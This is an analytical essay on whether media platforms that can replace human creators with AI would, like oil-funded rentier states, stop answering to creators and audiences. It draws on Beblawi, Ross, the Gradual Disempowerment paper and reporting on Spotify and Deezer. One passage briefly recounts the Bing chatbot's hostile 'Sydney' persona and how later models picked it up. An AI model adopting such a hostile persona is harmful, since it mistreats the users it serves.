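# The Rentier-State Analogy for Cultural Institutions That No Longer Need Human Creators

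## Rentier states and the claim about culture

The rentier-state analogy for cultural institutions is the claim that media firms and online platforms will become less responsive to people once AI lets them do without human creators. It borrows from a theory in political science that governments funded by oil money are less responsive to their citizens because they don't need to tax them.

Suppose a music streaming service takes in 100 million dollars a month from subscribers and would lose 80 million of it if musicians withdrew their recordings. Its managers have to listen when musicians complain about royalty rates or how its software picks the next song. Now suppose the service can generate its own tracks and most subscribers are happy with them. The same walkout would cost it 5 million a month. The musicians have the same complaints and are as free to leave as before, but the managers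 have far less reason to care. The analogy depends on how much an institution loses when the people who make its works stop supplying them.

### The theory about states

Economists use *rent* to mean income from owning or controlling something scarce, beyond what it takes to keep that thing in use. If a barrel of oil sells for 70 dollars and costs 10 to bring to market, including a normal return on the equipment, the other 60 dollars are rent. A *rentier state* draws much of its revenue from rents from abroad, such as oil income, rather than from taxing its citizens.

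Economists in the early twentieth century used the term "rentier state" for European states that lent money abroad. Hossein Mahdavy gave it its present meaning in a 1970 study of Iran's economic development. He used it for countries that regularly receive large rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments, including oil revenue and the fees that ships pay to pass through the Suez Canal. Mahdavy's interest was mainly economic. *The Rentier State*, a 1987 volume edited by Giacomo Luciani and the Egyptian banker Hazem Beblawi, drew attention to the political side.

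Beblawi (1987) lists four features of a rentier state in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*. Rents predominate in its economy, they come from abroad, only a few people help generate them, and the government is their main recipient. The Arab oil states of the time fitted this description closely. Oil supplied more than 90 per cent of their budget revenues, while no more than 2 or 3 per cent of the labour force worked in producing and distributing the oil wealth.

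Two of these conditions are important when applying the theory outside the Gulf. Beblawi requires that the rent come from abroad, because a class that lives on domestic rent still needs a productive population to pay it, and that only a few people generate it. A country that lives on foreign tourism is therefore not a rentier state, even if its beaches are natural, because most of its people work for the income. By his reasoning, a streaming service with millions of foreign subscribers would not qualify either, as long as a large population of musicians produced what the subscribers paid for.

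Beblawi argues that citizens who pay virtually no taxes demand much less say in government. The state budget becomes a programme of spending, without taxes for which citizens could ask something in return. This need not leave them poor. In the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait had the state buy land at prices that bore little relation to the market, to give notable families a stake in the new order, and Beblawi rates the public services of the oil states as usually adequate and sometimes excellent. But citizens received these services as the ruler's benevolence, which gave them no leverage over him. A streaming service that didn't need musicians might likewise keep a generous fund for them, but they would be in no position to bargain over the amount.

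Luciani made a related distinction between production states, which must tax a domestic economy and so have a stake in whether it thrives, and allocation states, which only need to distribute money. Moore, writing later in the *International Political Science Review*, put the argument the other way round in what he called the fiscal contract proposition: governments that depend on broad taxes tend to be more accountable and representative than others. He describes this as a very crude statement of the proposition.

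The theory is part of a larger literature on the "resource curse", a term used for several different claims. The political scientist Michael Ross uses it broadly in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2018), to mean harm to a country's economic, social or political well-being. For a long time most of the attention went to economic growth, which resource wealth seems to slow. *The Political Economy of the Resource Curse* (1999) reported that scholars had learned much about the economic problems of resource exporters but less about their political ones. Since 2001, hundreds of studies have examined the claim that resource wealth tends to harm a country's governance, which *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) calls the *political resource curse*. The part of this claim that bears on culture is that resource revenue makes governments less accountable, by mechanisms that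 *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) set out to identify. Accountability is a separate matter from growth, since a service that generated its own music might grow faster than all its rivals and still ignore the musicians who wrote to it.

### What *Gradual Disempowerment* argues

The idea that AI could do to other institutions what oil does to states comes from recent writing on AI risk. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its own institutions without a sudden takeover by machines. They ask why the economy, culture and states each give people roughly what they want.

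People influence the economy and the state partly through explicit control, by voting, choosing what to buy, boycotting companies and going on strike. They also exert influence without trying, because these systems run on their labour and thought. Someone can buy coffee because she has money, and she has money mainly because somebody needs her work. Governments have to take into account that soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent of national output for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

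If AI takes over the labour and thinking that people do now, people will have less influence as both workers and consumers. A strike puts little pressure on an employer who can replace the strikers with AI, and consumers without wages have little to spend. This can happen without anyone plotting it, because firms and governments that keep humans in these roles fall behind those that use AI.

The paper discusses rentier states only in its chapter on states. It argues that governments' need for their citizens' taxes, labour and military service pushed them toward public education and wider political rights. Oil states show how a government can grow more independent of its people when it needs them less. The same could happen elsewhere if AI systems come to produce most of the taxable wealth.

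The chapter on culture makes a different argument. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, practices and beliefs as variants that compete to spread, much as organisms do, and that have so far depended on human hosts. This dependence has protected people in two ways. A good recipe or a workable method of settling disputes often spread because the communities that adopted it did well. A harmful creed could do only limited damage, because a creed that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. AI systems that write, pass on and select cultural works could weaken both protections.

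The chapter's early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models, some of which adopt the same manner after a few lines of prompting. The chapter acknowledges that Sydney did little harm and presents it as a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines can easily reproduce it. Nobody in the example pays for or withholds anything, and the chapter has no counterpart to a tax.

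Applying the rentier comparison to culture joins two arguments that the paper keeps apart. It takes the claim, from the chapter on states, that an institution neglects people whose contribution it no longer needs, and applies it to the subject of the chapter on culture. The culture chapter's own argument is about ideas and their human hosts. It applies fully only when machines replace the audience as well as the creators, because a song that needs human listeners still needs human hosts. The rentier argument is about organisations, and requires only that musicians become dispensable, even if the listeners remain human. Because of this difference, it is a nearer prospect, but the evolutionary reasoning doesn't support it. Its defenders have to show separately that needing creators was what kept cultural institutions responsive.

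The paper's appendix comes close to the idea in its list of ways the three systems act on one another. It mentions companies that buy media outlets and commission works, and governments that fund art, but it doesn't compare a media company to an oil state. Later work still applies the comparison to states. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) repeats it for governments that would tax AI capital instead of workers. It adds that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Beblawi's account of the Gulf and confuses an unaccountable government with a stingy one. No author seems to have argued the cultural version at any length, so anyone assessing it has to assemble the argument from these parts.

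### From states to companies

Published work has come closest to culture by extending the comparison from governments to firms. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay by Drago that he and Rudolf Laine expanded into a series in 2025, applies it to "powerful actors", meaning states, companies and other large organisations. Drago argues that these actors look after ordinary people because people bring them money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten their hold on power.

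Drago and Laine's example from business is the technology industry. Silicon Valley firms have paid very high salaries and added free meals and laundry because they and their competitors needed scarce engineers. The laundry earns the firm almost nothing, but the firm provides it because an unhappy engineer can go elsewhere. Once AI can do the engineer's job, the employer has no more reason to provide free laundry than an oil state has to educate a workforce it will never tax. Drago is comparing incentives and does not claim that AI would literally behave like a mineral.

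This helps the cultural version, since most media institutions are companies. But the slogan about taxation and representation does not apply to a firm and its staff, because their relationship is a wage bargain that involves no taxes or votes. The simpler point still applies that people can ask for things from an organisation that needs them.

A larger difference concerns the customers. Drago and Laine expect most firms that sell to the public to fade away because their customers will have lost their wages. Similarly, they argue that people may well still want human teachers, but that nobody with money will have an incentive to pay for the schools. The imaginary music service, by contrast, still has subscribers with money to spend. *The Intelligence Curse* thus supports the part of the cultural claim that concerns musicians, but it says little about how a company treats an audience that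 can still pay. Replying to readers online, one of the two conceded that the series neglects culture and referred them to the culture chapter of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which contains the argument about hosts.

### Responsive to whom?

Much of the dispute depends on distinguishing creators from the audience. *Creators* are the people who make cultural works, such as writers, musicians, performers, reporters and video makers. The *audience* is the people who read, watch, listen to or play those works and give money or attention in return. A *cultural platform* is a service that distributes works to an audience and sets the terms for those who supply them.

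On social media, those terms consist largely of visibility. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) presents a model in which a platform rewards independent creators by showing their work to more viewers and sometimes by paying them too. The platform has a strong hold over creators, but it also depends on them, because viewers engage less when creators put in less effort. The rentier analogy describes a platform that no longer depends on human creators and would lose little revenue if they withdrew their work.

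*Responsiveness* is how far an institution changes its conduct when the people affected want something different. The term means little unless we specify which people. For example, musicians want higher royalties, while listeners want cheaper subscriptions. If a streaming service replaced half its catalogue with generated tracks and used the savings to cut its price, it would become less responsive to musicians and more responsive to listeners. The analogy is easiest to state as institutions becoming "less responsive to people", but that wording obscures the difference between these groups.

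The case for the analogy begins with creators, because a platform that can do without them has lost its strongest reason to answer to them. Defenders of the analogy can add that the audience also loses wherever creators used their leverage for purposes the audience shared.

One objection is that the analogy misidentifies the taxpayers. An oil state escapes accountability to its citizens because its money comes from elsewhere, whereas the music service's money still comes from its listeners, and musicians look more like its suppliers than its citizens. Another objection is that a subscriber can switch to a rival much more easily than a Kuwaiti who dislikes the budget can change countries. Some critics also doubt the theory about states itself. If oil weakens accountability only in certain countries or periods, or hardly at all, the comparison gives much less reason to worry about a music service.

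## The case for the analogy: how platforms could stop answering to creators

A government or company that no longer needs people can still choose to listen to them, so defenders of the analogy have to explain how independence turns into neglect. In his 2001 article on oil states, Ross sorted the explanations he found in case studies into three effects, and his statistical tests gave at least limited support to each. The *rentier effect* is that governments with oil revenue keep taxes low, spend heavily on patronage and stop independent groups from forming. The *repression effect* is that the same revenue pays for soldiers and police. The *modernization effect* is that a country can grow rich on oil without the education and skilled work that helped people elsewhere to demand a say in government.

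These effects can all operate at once. Each has some counterpart on a cultural platform, but some counterparts are much closer than others.

### Not having to ask

Historians trace demands for representation in early modern England and France to rulers' attempts to raise taxes. Ross calls the converse, that untaxed citizens demand less representation, the taxation effect. He cites Jill Crystal's finding that the governments of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to their merchants after the discovery of oil. The effect may also work in reverse. Laurie Brand argued that in Jordan, a fall in foreign aid and in money sent home by workers abroad increased pressure for political representation in the 1980s.

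On a platform, creators' work corresponds to the tax, and the terms creators get for it depend on what the platform could earn without them.

Suppose a platform earns 100 a month, before paying creators but after its other costs, from an audience that comes for the creators' work. Without the creators it would earn 30. Suppose also that the creators bargain as one body, could earn nothing elsewhere, and split the gain from working together equally with the platform. The gain is 70, so the creators get 35 and the platform keeps 65. If AI raises what the platform could earn alone to 90, the gain shrinks to 10, so the creators get 5 and the platform keeps 95. The creators get less even though their work is as popular as before and the audience still pays 100.

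In general, if the platform could earn F without the creators, the creators get (100 − F)/2. They earn less as F rises, even if the platform never publishes a generated track, because being able to do so improves its bargaining position. Counting the AI tracks on a service could therefore understate how far bargaining power has shifted.

The equal split is an assumption, but the creators' pay would fall by six-sevenths under any fixed split. The result depends more on what they could earn elsewhere. If they could earn 5, they would get 7.5 from the platform after the change. If they could earn 20, they would leave, because the two sides would make a total of 110 separately and only 100 together.

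The comparison with taxes works less well on the creators' side. Citizens have less to complain about when oil replaces taxes, because they keep more of their money, but musicians lose income when generated tracks replace recordings. Musicians will probably demand more than before and get less, whereas Ross's lightly taxed citizens stop making demands. John Waterbury doubted the taxation effect even for the Middle East. Harsh taxes there had provoked revolts, especially in the countryside, but he saw no sign that they had led to pressure for democracy. Musicians' anger can likewise fail to win them what they demand.

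Music generators also differ from oil in that they learned from musicians' work, whereas citizens don't create the oil they live above. The critic Ted Gioia argues in his newsletter, The Honest Broker, that the big platforms already make their money from work they don't create, and that AI could let them go on earning after the creators have gone. The one catch he sees is that AI systems need enormous amounts of human work to train on. He reports that Suno, which makes a music generator, admitted in a court filing that it used essentially all the music files on the web. But musicians who stop recording today can't take back what a model has already learned. Their past work gives them leverage mainly where copyright law lets them charge for its use.

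One could test for this mechanism by comparing genres within a single service. Creators' terms should get worse where generated work is a close substitute and hold steady where it is a poor one, while audiences keep paying about as much as before. If terms got worse everywhere at the same rate, a glut of musicians or a lack of rival services would be a likelier cause. Even better evidence would be a change like the Jordanian reversal, in which musicians got better offers after a court ruling made generated music expensive.

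### Favours and organisation

Oil revenue also pays for patronage, which Ross treats as a separate part of the rentier effect. Scholars have argued that spending programmes reduced the pressure for democracy in Saudi Arabia and Libya, and that Mexico's 1970s oil boom helped sustain one-party rule. A platform could similarly pay a few stars well, or set up a fund for creators and decide for itself who gets the money.

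Such payments are easy to misread, though, because a singer whose fans would follow her to another service gets paid for her leverage, as in any ordinary bargain. Favours other than money can be misread too. Liz Pelly, a journalist who has covered Spotify since 2016, says in Phantom Power's podcast interview *The Perfect Playlist Problem* that the major record labels have had staff whose job was to deal with Spotify's playlist editors and who sent them spreadsheets of priorities. Independent musicians fill in a form two to three weeks before a song comes out. The major labels own much of the music that subscribers expect to find, and Spotify would be in trouble without them, so their access reflects leverage even though it looks like a ruler's favour to notable families.

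Patronage in Ross's sense would instead go to creators who could embarrass the platform, for instance by testifying to lawmakers. It would exceed what their audience was worth and stop once the trouble had passed. A ruler pays for quiet because angry citizens might overthrow him, but a platform that could withstand a walkout has much less to fear. It might still pay for good publicity, or to keep legislators from intervening. If so, creator funds could be largest while AI can only partly replace creators, and shrink later.

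The remaining part of Ross's rentier effect is that oil-rich governments keep independent groups from forming. In one version, the missing group is an independent business class like those that helped bring democracy to England and France. In another, it is all the associations between the family and the state. Scholars disagree about whether governments do this on purpose. Kiren Aziz Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments deliberately destroyed independent civic institutions in the 1970s. Ruth First saw no consistent policy against a local business class in Libya, though she thought the state's own ventures left that class little room.

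Platforms don't have to scatter their creators, who already live in different countries, mostly never meet, and compete for the same viewers. The Honest Broker describes a woman with 713,000 followers on TikTok whose videos drew 11 million views and earned her $1.85 over five months. TikTok makes almost none of its own videos, so it depends heavily on its creators as a group, but it hardly depends on her individually.

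Suppose the illustrative platform has a thousand creators, and losing any one of them alone would cost it only 0.02 a month, because viewers would watch somebody else. If each creator bargains separately and gets half of that, together they receive 10. They would get 35 by bargaining as a group, so organising is worth 25 to them. After AI has raised the platform's fallback to 90, even a perfectly united group gets only 5, so organising can't be worth more than that. Creators would have less reason to pay dues or risk a dispute. The platform wouldn't have to do anything to discourage them, whereas an oil state has to spend some of its revenue on blocking or absorbing independent groups.

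Platforms can also make scattered creators bid against one another. In *You choose the mood you seek* (2025), a former Spotify employee of ten years describes Discovery Mode, a programme in which artists accept a lower royalty rate for the prospect of promotion by the company's algorithms. An artist who joins may draw listeners away from the others, but if everyone joins, none of them gains an advantage and all of them earn less. He objected inside the company that the scheme benefited Spotify at artists' collective expense. If musicians could act together, they could all refuse to join.

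The version about associations has a parallel in lo-fi hip-hop, a style of mellow instrumental music. In the early 2010s its producers swapped tracks on SoundCloud, an audio-sharing site, and in online forums. Pelly told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that once playlists became the main way to hear the style, fans grew more attached to the playlists than to the artists on them. Producers then had a reason to keep making the sound playlist listeners expected.

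All of this happened before AI could have caused it, so group formation is a difficult mechanism to test. Weak organisation among video makers today is little evidence either way. Better evidence would be an established creators' association that lost members, or lost its recognition as a bargaining partner, soon after good substitutes for its members' work appeared.

### Punishment without an army

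Oil revenue can also pay for armed force. Ross cites Theda Skocpol's observation that Iran spent much of its oil wealth on the military before the 1979 revolution, and John Clark's account of the Republic of Congo, where an oil boom in the 1990s let the government build up its army and train a special presidential guard. Ross also allows for a less sinister reason. Oil and minerals are often concentrated in one region, and a government may need troops because the wealth has caused a conflict there.

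A platform can show a creator's work to fewer people (demotion), stop it from earning money (demonetisation) or remove it altogether (delisting). A creator who lives on streams or views can lose most of her income this way. Unlike a state, though, a platform has no army and can't imprison anyone, and she can still complain about it elsewhere.

Money also plays a different role. Soldiers are expensive, and oil gives a government more to spend on them, whereas AI would make punishment itself cheaper. Demoting a musician costs a platform almost nothing beyond what her songs would have earned it, and it loses little of that revenue if a generated track would keep the same listener listening. On the illustrative platform, removing every creator would cost 70 a month before the change in technology and 10 after it.

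Platforms have ordinary reasons to demote or remove work. A Spotify spokesperson says in GBH's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) that the company penalises or takes down content that misleads listeners, infringes artists' rights or abuses the service. The same article reports that Deezer, a French streaming company, took AI-generated songs out of its curated and automated playlists, a demotion that favoured human musicians. A rise in removals would therefore not prove that the mechanism is at work. A better test would compare creators who publicly criticise a platform or organise against it with similar creators who keep quiet. If the critics lost more visibility, and the gap was widest in genres where AI could replace them, that would be good evidence of the mechanism. Outsiders would have trouble making this comparison without the platform's ranking data.

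### Fewer trained creators

Modernization theorists hold that growth leads to democracy through the social changes that usually accompany it. Ross relies mainly on Ronald Inglehart's version, in which education makes people better able to organise and communicate, and specialised skills give workers more bargaining power against elites. Oil can make a country rich without much education or many specialised workers. Inglehart remarked that if wealth alone were enough, Kuwait and Libya would be model democracies. This effect works through society and doesn't require government action.

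Cultural platforms could likewise keep growing while fewer people learn to make things well. A composer may learn the trade by writing advertising jingles, and a reporter by covering council meetings. If AI takes over these routine jobs, fewer people will become skilled enough that anyone has to bargain with them.

Drago and Laine expect a similar process, which they call "pyramid replacement", in offices. They argue that firms will begin by hiring fewer juniors, because AI will do entry-level work much more cheaply and a hiring freeze is less painful than mass layoffs. But junior work is also how employees learn a firm well enough to manage it later. Their forecast is about large office-based companies. Most musicians and video makers never had a junior post to lose, so they would instead get fewer small commissions.

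A shortage of skilled creators would raise the pay of those who remained if platforms still badly needed them. But suppose the illustrative platform can already earn 90 alone, and a decline in skill reduces what it earns with creators from 100 to 95. The creators' share then falls from 5 to 2.5. The gain from working with creators shrinks both when the platform earns more alone and when it earns less with them.

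There is also reason to doubt that the number of creators will fall. Many people make music without expecting to be paid, and GBH notes that Daniel Ek, then Spotify's chief executive, praised AI for making music easier to produce. More people could release songs while fewer make a living from them. Inglehart's argument is about those who make a living, because bargaining power comes from skills that are hard to replace. Researchers looking for the effect would have to count first paid commissions and first jobs, then wait some years to see whether creators' bargaining power declined as those counts did.

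### Spotify's commissioned background music

One streaming platform has already reduced its reliance on artists who earn royalties by using cheap human labour. In December 2024 Harper's Magazine published a report by Pelly, which she developed in her book *Mood Machine*. According to The Fader's summary, *Spotify is populating its playlists with “ghost artists”* (2024), Spotify was placing large amounts of music from a small group of little-known musicians on some of its biggest playlists. The tracks carried lower royalty rates, which helped the company's profit margins, and they were common in lo-fi hip-hop, ambient music and jazz.

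Pelly told KQED that research Spotify commissioned in 2012 found that many users didn't care much which artist they heard. They wanted to choose a mood or an activity and let the music play in the background. The next year Spotify bought Tunigo, which made playlists of this kind, and went on to build playlists for studying, sleeping and working out.

By 2017 Spotify had a programme called Perfect Fit Content to supply these playlists. Pelly told KJZZ (2025), an Arizona radio station, that a team ran it with a list of approved production companies. These companies already commissioned stock music for advertisements and videos. According to the KQED interview, they also paid musicians upfront for music meant for particular playlists, and released the tracks under invented names and biographies. The musicians rarely got a cut of the royalties. Most of those Pelly interviewed knew little about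 where their music went or what the companies had agreed with Spotify.

Pelly says that senior staff pointed playlist editors to the tracks and encouraged them to add more. Most editors disliked the arrangement, and Spotify eventually hired new ones to handle it. By 2023, she says, such tracks made up over 90 per cent of the music on hundreds of playlists. Far Out's *Spotify accused of using ghost artists to minimise royalty payments* reports an earlier analysis by the writer David Turner, which found that music from Epidemic Sound, a Swedish stock-music company, had replaced well-known artists such as Brian Eno and Jon Hopkins on a playlist called "Ambient Chill".

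Spotify has answered these charges more than once. Gramophone's *Spotify’s ‘fake artists’ are the inevitable consequence of treating music like wallpaper* quotes a denial the company issued in July 2017, after early press reports about "fake artists". Spotify said that it had never created such artists, owned no rights in the music, and paid royalties on every track. The denial is consistent with Pelly's later account, in which outside companies made the music and Spotify paid a lower rate for it.

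In a reply to Pelly's reporting, printed in MIDiA Research's *Background music is a short-term win for DSPs*, Spotify said that there was demand for mood and background music, that editors chose what listeners responded to, and that none of the licensing agreements promised a place on any playlist. That last point conflicts with the KQED presenter's summary, in which Spotify gave the tracks priority in exchange for lower royalties, but not with Pelly's claim about pressure on editors. Managers can favour cheap tracks without promising the suppliers anything.

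The company also told NPR, in the article that GBH carried, that this kind of content was "a very small portion of the music available" on the service. That may well be true of the catalogue, but the figure that matters for musicians is the share of listening, which Spotify didn't give in its statement. A few thousand tracks would be a negligible part of Spotify's library and could still account for most of what people hear on a popular sleep playlist.

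*You choose the mood you seek* may be the most useful testimony, because the former employee who wrote it dislikes Pelly's book. He calls the book journalism in the service of a grudge and complains that she never interviewed him. But he confirms that the company secretly favored certain background music with lower royalties, and says he fought the practice throughout his time there. He didn't resign over it, partly because he doubted that it did enough practical damage for ending it to solve much.

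These accounts are good evidence that Spotify favoured cheaper music where listeners wouldn't notice the difference, but they don't establish how much royalty-earning artists lost. Humans still made the music, so Spotify still depended on creators. But it had moved some of its listening from musicians with names, fans and continuing royalties to musicians who had none of these and were in a far weaker position to make demands. In terms of the illustrative platform, Spotify had raised its fallback for one part of the catalogue.

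Unlike an oil state, which can't add oil to its territory, a platform can make creators easier to replace by changing how people listen. In the Phantom Power interview, Pelly argues that mood playlists encourage people to form a relationship with the playlist instead of the artist, and so prepare them to accept AI-generated music. This is plausible, but it is hard to tell whether Spotify changed what these listeners wanted or gave them what they already wanted. Pelly herself told KQED that people listened to commercial radio in much the same way.

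### From pay to content

The mechanisms so far mostly affect what creators earn. They don't by themselves show that culture would stop reflecting what human beings want to make and hear, which is the claim that interests most people, because pay doesn't determine creative control. A poet can earn nothing from her poems and still decide every word, and a well-paid screenwriter may have to rewrite a film to order.

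The bargaining example shows one way pay and content could be connected. Suppose that musicians want the platform to recommend more unfamiliar artists, and that this would cost it 15 a month because listeners skip more songs. If the platform could earn only 30 alone, working with the musicians would add 70, and adopting the rule would still leave 55 to share with them. If it could earn 90 alone, working with them would add only 10, less than the rule would cost, so it would refuse the rule even if they offered to play for nothing. Creators who lose leverage over pay therefore also lose the ability to bargain for anything else.

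This shows that creators could have used their leverage to get such a rule before, but the history of streaming gives some reason to doubt that they did. Pelly told KQED that musicians with varied catalogues noticed that only their softer, more straightforward songs did well on playlists. In the Phantom Power interview, she describes a pop songwriter who kept meeting people at writing sessions who wanted to make "a Spotify song". These musicians were still earning royalties, and Spotify still needed them as a group, but their music was already changing to suit the service.

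The cause in these cases seems to have been the way Spotify chose what to play. One former employee told Pelly that changes that look sinister in retrospect often came from someone whose job was to improve a number, such as how long people kept listening. *You choose the mood you seek* argues that the company's devotion to machine learning did far more harm than its cheap background music. It reports that simple queries its author put together in a couple of hours always gave better musical results than the company's elaborate recommendation systems. If this is right, a platform can narrow what people hear while paying musicians as much as ever, and a platform with no musicians to pay could widen it by measuring success differently.

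Defenders of the analogy would therefore need to find cases in which creators used their bargaining power to make a service carry something its managers would otherwise have left out. They would also need to show that it disappeared when the creators lost that power, and that the audience couldn't have got it back by asking.

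## The objection that audiences, not creators, are the taxpayers

A platform that no longer needs creators still gets its money from an audience, whereas an oil state can do without its citizens' taxes. Critics of the analogy can therefore argue that creators resemble a state's workforce and the audience its taxpayers. If a government replaced its clerks with machines but kept taxing everybody, it would have less reason to listen to clerks but as much reason as before to listen to taxpayers.

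The bargaining example strengthens the objection. AI raised what the platform could earn without creators from 30 to 90, but all of that 90 still came from the audience. If a hundred subscribers bring in 1 each, and losing one lowers what the platform can earn by one per cent, with or without creators, then each departure costs the platform 0.65 before AI, when it keeps 65 after paying creators, and 0.95 afterwards, when it keeps 95. The platform now has more reason to please its subscribers, because it passes on so little of their money to creators.

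Defenders can answer that in most countries the workers and the taxpayers are the same people, so the history of states doesn't easily show which role gave them political influence. Kulveit and colleagues credit both. The Gulf separates the roles to some extent. Kuwait and Qatar rely on foreigners for most of their labour, yet those foreigners have almost no political say, which favours the critics. But a government can deport a foreign worker and hire another, so a state can need its workers as a group while hardly needing any one of them. TikTok is in much the same position with its video makers.

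### Needing creators and needing an audience

An institution can need creators, an audience, both or neither. Spotify needs both, because its subscribers expect to find the major labels' music. The Esterházy princes, who employed Joseph Haydn for much of his career, needed a composer and an orchestra, but they paid for them out of their own wealth, so they didn't have to sell tickets.

A feed of AI-generated video comes closest to a service that needs only an audience. Meta's *Bringing Vibes to Europe* (2025) presents Vibes as a place to make, remix and share short generated videos. Users still come up with the ideas, so Vibes still needs creators, but they don't have to know how to film, act or edit.

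| | Needs an audience | Doesn't need an audience |
|---|---|---|
| Needs creators | Spotify | The Esterházy court |
| Doesn't need creators | Meta's Vibes, if it had to pay its own way | No lasting institution |

A rentier state belongs in the empty cell because it needs neither its citizens' work nor their taxes. A music service that replaced its musicians would join Vibes in the cell to the left, because it would still need its listeners. Defenders of the analogy can therefore argue that an audience without creators is a weak check on a platform, or that platforms could eventually do without the audience too.

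### What creators do that customers can't

Customers can buy, click, skip and cancel. Creators can also refuse to work, and sometimes do over matters other than pay. In January 2022 Neil Young withdrew his songs from Spotify over what he called false information about Covid vaccines on Joe Rogan's podcast, and Joni Mitchell followed. Within a week Spotify announced that it would add an advisory to podcast episodes that discussed Covid, though it kept the podcast. This is close to the case defenders need, in which creators get a service to carry something its managers had left out. But some listeners were cancelling their subscriptions at the same time, so the change can't be credited to the musicians alone.

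Creators also speak for groups too small to matter much as customers. If two per cent of a service's subscribers speak Breton and would like more songs in it, few of them will cancel over this, since they subscribe for other music as well. A Breton songwriter will write the songs anyway and press playlist editors to include them. But AI could generate passable Breton songs for next to nothing, so a service might do it even for a very small audience. Breton speakers would then have more to listen to, but the generated songs would not come from people with local grievances, such as a complaint about the school.

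Unlike audiences, creators also start things nobody has asked for. Records of what people played last month can't show demand for a style that doesn't exist yet. Lo-fi hip-hop producers were swapping tracks before there was a playlist to make them for. Still, a generator could produce thousands of odd variations and keep the ones people replay, and someone typing prompts into Vibes may hit on a new kind of joke. The case for human originators depends on how many good ideas look bad at first, since a system that judges by early reactions would discard them.

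Finally, creators can expose their employers. In 1999 the *Los Angeles Times* published a special issue of its magazine about a new sports arena, the Staples Center, and shared the profits with the arena. The articles didn't mention this arrangement. Hundreds of the paper's journalists signed a protest, and the paper then published a long investigation by its own media reporter, David Shaw. If software had written the paper's articles, there would have been no journalists to sign a protest.

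These examples depend to varying degrees on the institution needing its creators. Young's protest had force because Spotify wanted his songs. But Pelly didn't work for Spotify when she reported on its background music, and a company that dismissed all its creators would leave many people with a motive to investigate it. Creators have a different role from taxpayers. They are more like the independent associations in Ross's account of oil states, which organise people and voice complaints that individuals would keep to themselves.

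### Measured demand and other interests

A platform responds to measured demand when it adjusts to what people play, skip, buy and cancel. If subscribers replay one song and skip another, it offers them more like the first. A service that needs its audience has a strong reason to do this well, and replacing musicians doesn't weaken that reason.

People also have interests that these choices don't reveal. Someone who falls asleep to a playlist registers hours of uninterrupted approval.

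Audiences' choices can fail to express other interests even when everyone is attentive and well informed, because no single choice affects the outcome much. Suppose a generated service costs 2 dollars a month less than one with human musicians, and a million subscribers would each give up 5 dollars a month to live in a country where people can still make a living from music. One subscriber's departure has almost no effect on the number of working musicians, so she saves 2 dollars by switching, whatever the others do. If they all switch, each saves 2 dollars but loses something worth 5, so a platform that followed their choices perfectly would leave them all worse off.

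A musicians' union that limited generated tracks could protect this interest, even if its members cared only about their own wages. A law or a public subsidy could also protect it, and listeners can vote for those. Creators' loss of leverage therefore matters most where listeners' other ways of acting together are weak.

### What Deezer's listeners know and want

Choices can also mislead when people are uninformed, and Deezer has collected evidence that they are. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) is the company's own account of a poll it commissioned from Ipsos, a market-research firm. Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, and 6,672 of them used music streaming. Eighty per cent of all respondents agreed that services should clearly label both fully AI-generated music and music made with some help from AI.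 Among the streaming users, 72 per cent wanted to know when a platform recommended a fully generated track.

Fewer people wanted to avoid AI music than wanted it labelled. Only 41 per cent of streaming users said they would like to filter it out. Music Week's *Deezer/Ipsos survey reveals 1 in 2 users now have AI music* (2026) reports that 43 per cent would skip it unheard. Yet 61 per cent told Ipsos they would listen at least once, out of curiosity. The two figures total more than 100 per cent, so at least some people said both.

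Answers also vary by country and can change quickly. In Brazil, 61 per cent of respondents considered AI a potentially valuable tool for making music, compared with 35 per cent across the whole survey. In the United States, that share fell by 17 points in a year, to 37 per cent.

In the poll, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Deezer then looked at the collections of more than 53,000 people who had joined it from other services in October 2026, and found at least one such track in nearly 57 per cent of those collections.

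Ipsos polled streaming users in general, while Deezer examined people who had just switched to Deezer, who may save more music than most or differ in other ways. The two results therefore don't show that at least 31 per cent of listeners are mistaken, as they would if both covered the same people. One generated track among thousands was also enough to put someone in the 57 per cent.

The result is also sensitive to errors in Deezer's detection software, because even a low error rate per song could misclassify many listeners. Among listeners with 1,000 saved songs each, all made by humans, about 63 per cent would appear to have AI music if the software wrongly flagged one human song in 1,000 and its errors were independent. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000, about 10 per cent would.

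Many people have nonetheless probably saved generated music without knowing it. In the first edition of the survey, 97 per cent of participants failed to tell AI-generated music from human music (Deezer, 2025). *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) describes the test as a blind comparison of two AI songs and one human one. Listeners who can't hear the difference need to be told which songs are generated before they can act on a preference.

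A recommendation system treats a saved song as a sign that the listener wants more like it. The listener may like the sound, but might have deleted the song on learning where it came from. Alexis Lanternier, Deezer's chief executive, describes a similar split in The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*. He says that people replay AI songs they like as they would any other song, but feel much less attachment to the artists behind them. Play counts alone would not measure this weaker attachment.

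Deezer's response is good evidence for the critics, up to a point. In June 2025 the company began labelling albums that contain fully generated tracks, and it keeps those tracks out of its recommendations. In October 2026 it announced a switch, which listeners can turn on or off, that will also remove the tracks from search results, along with the albums and artists they belong to. Lanternier told Reuters in November that the switch would arrive in December. It won't cover music made with some AI assistance, which he said is harder to detect, although four-fifths of respondents wanted labels on that too. Deezer still carries generated music, since Lanternier thinks that streams of it should still earn royalties.

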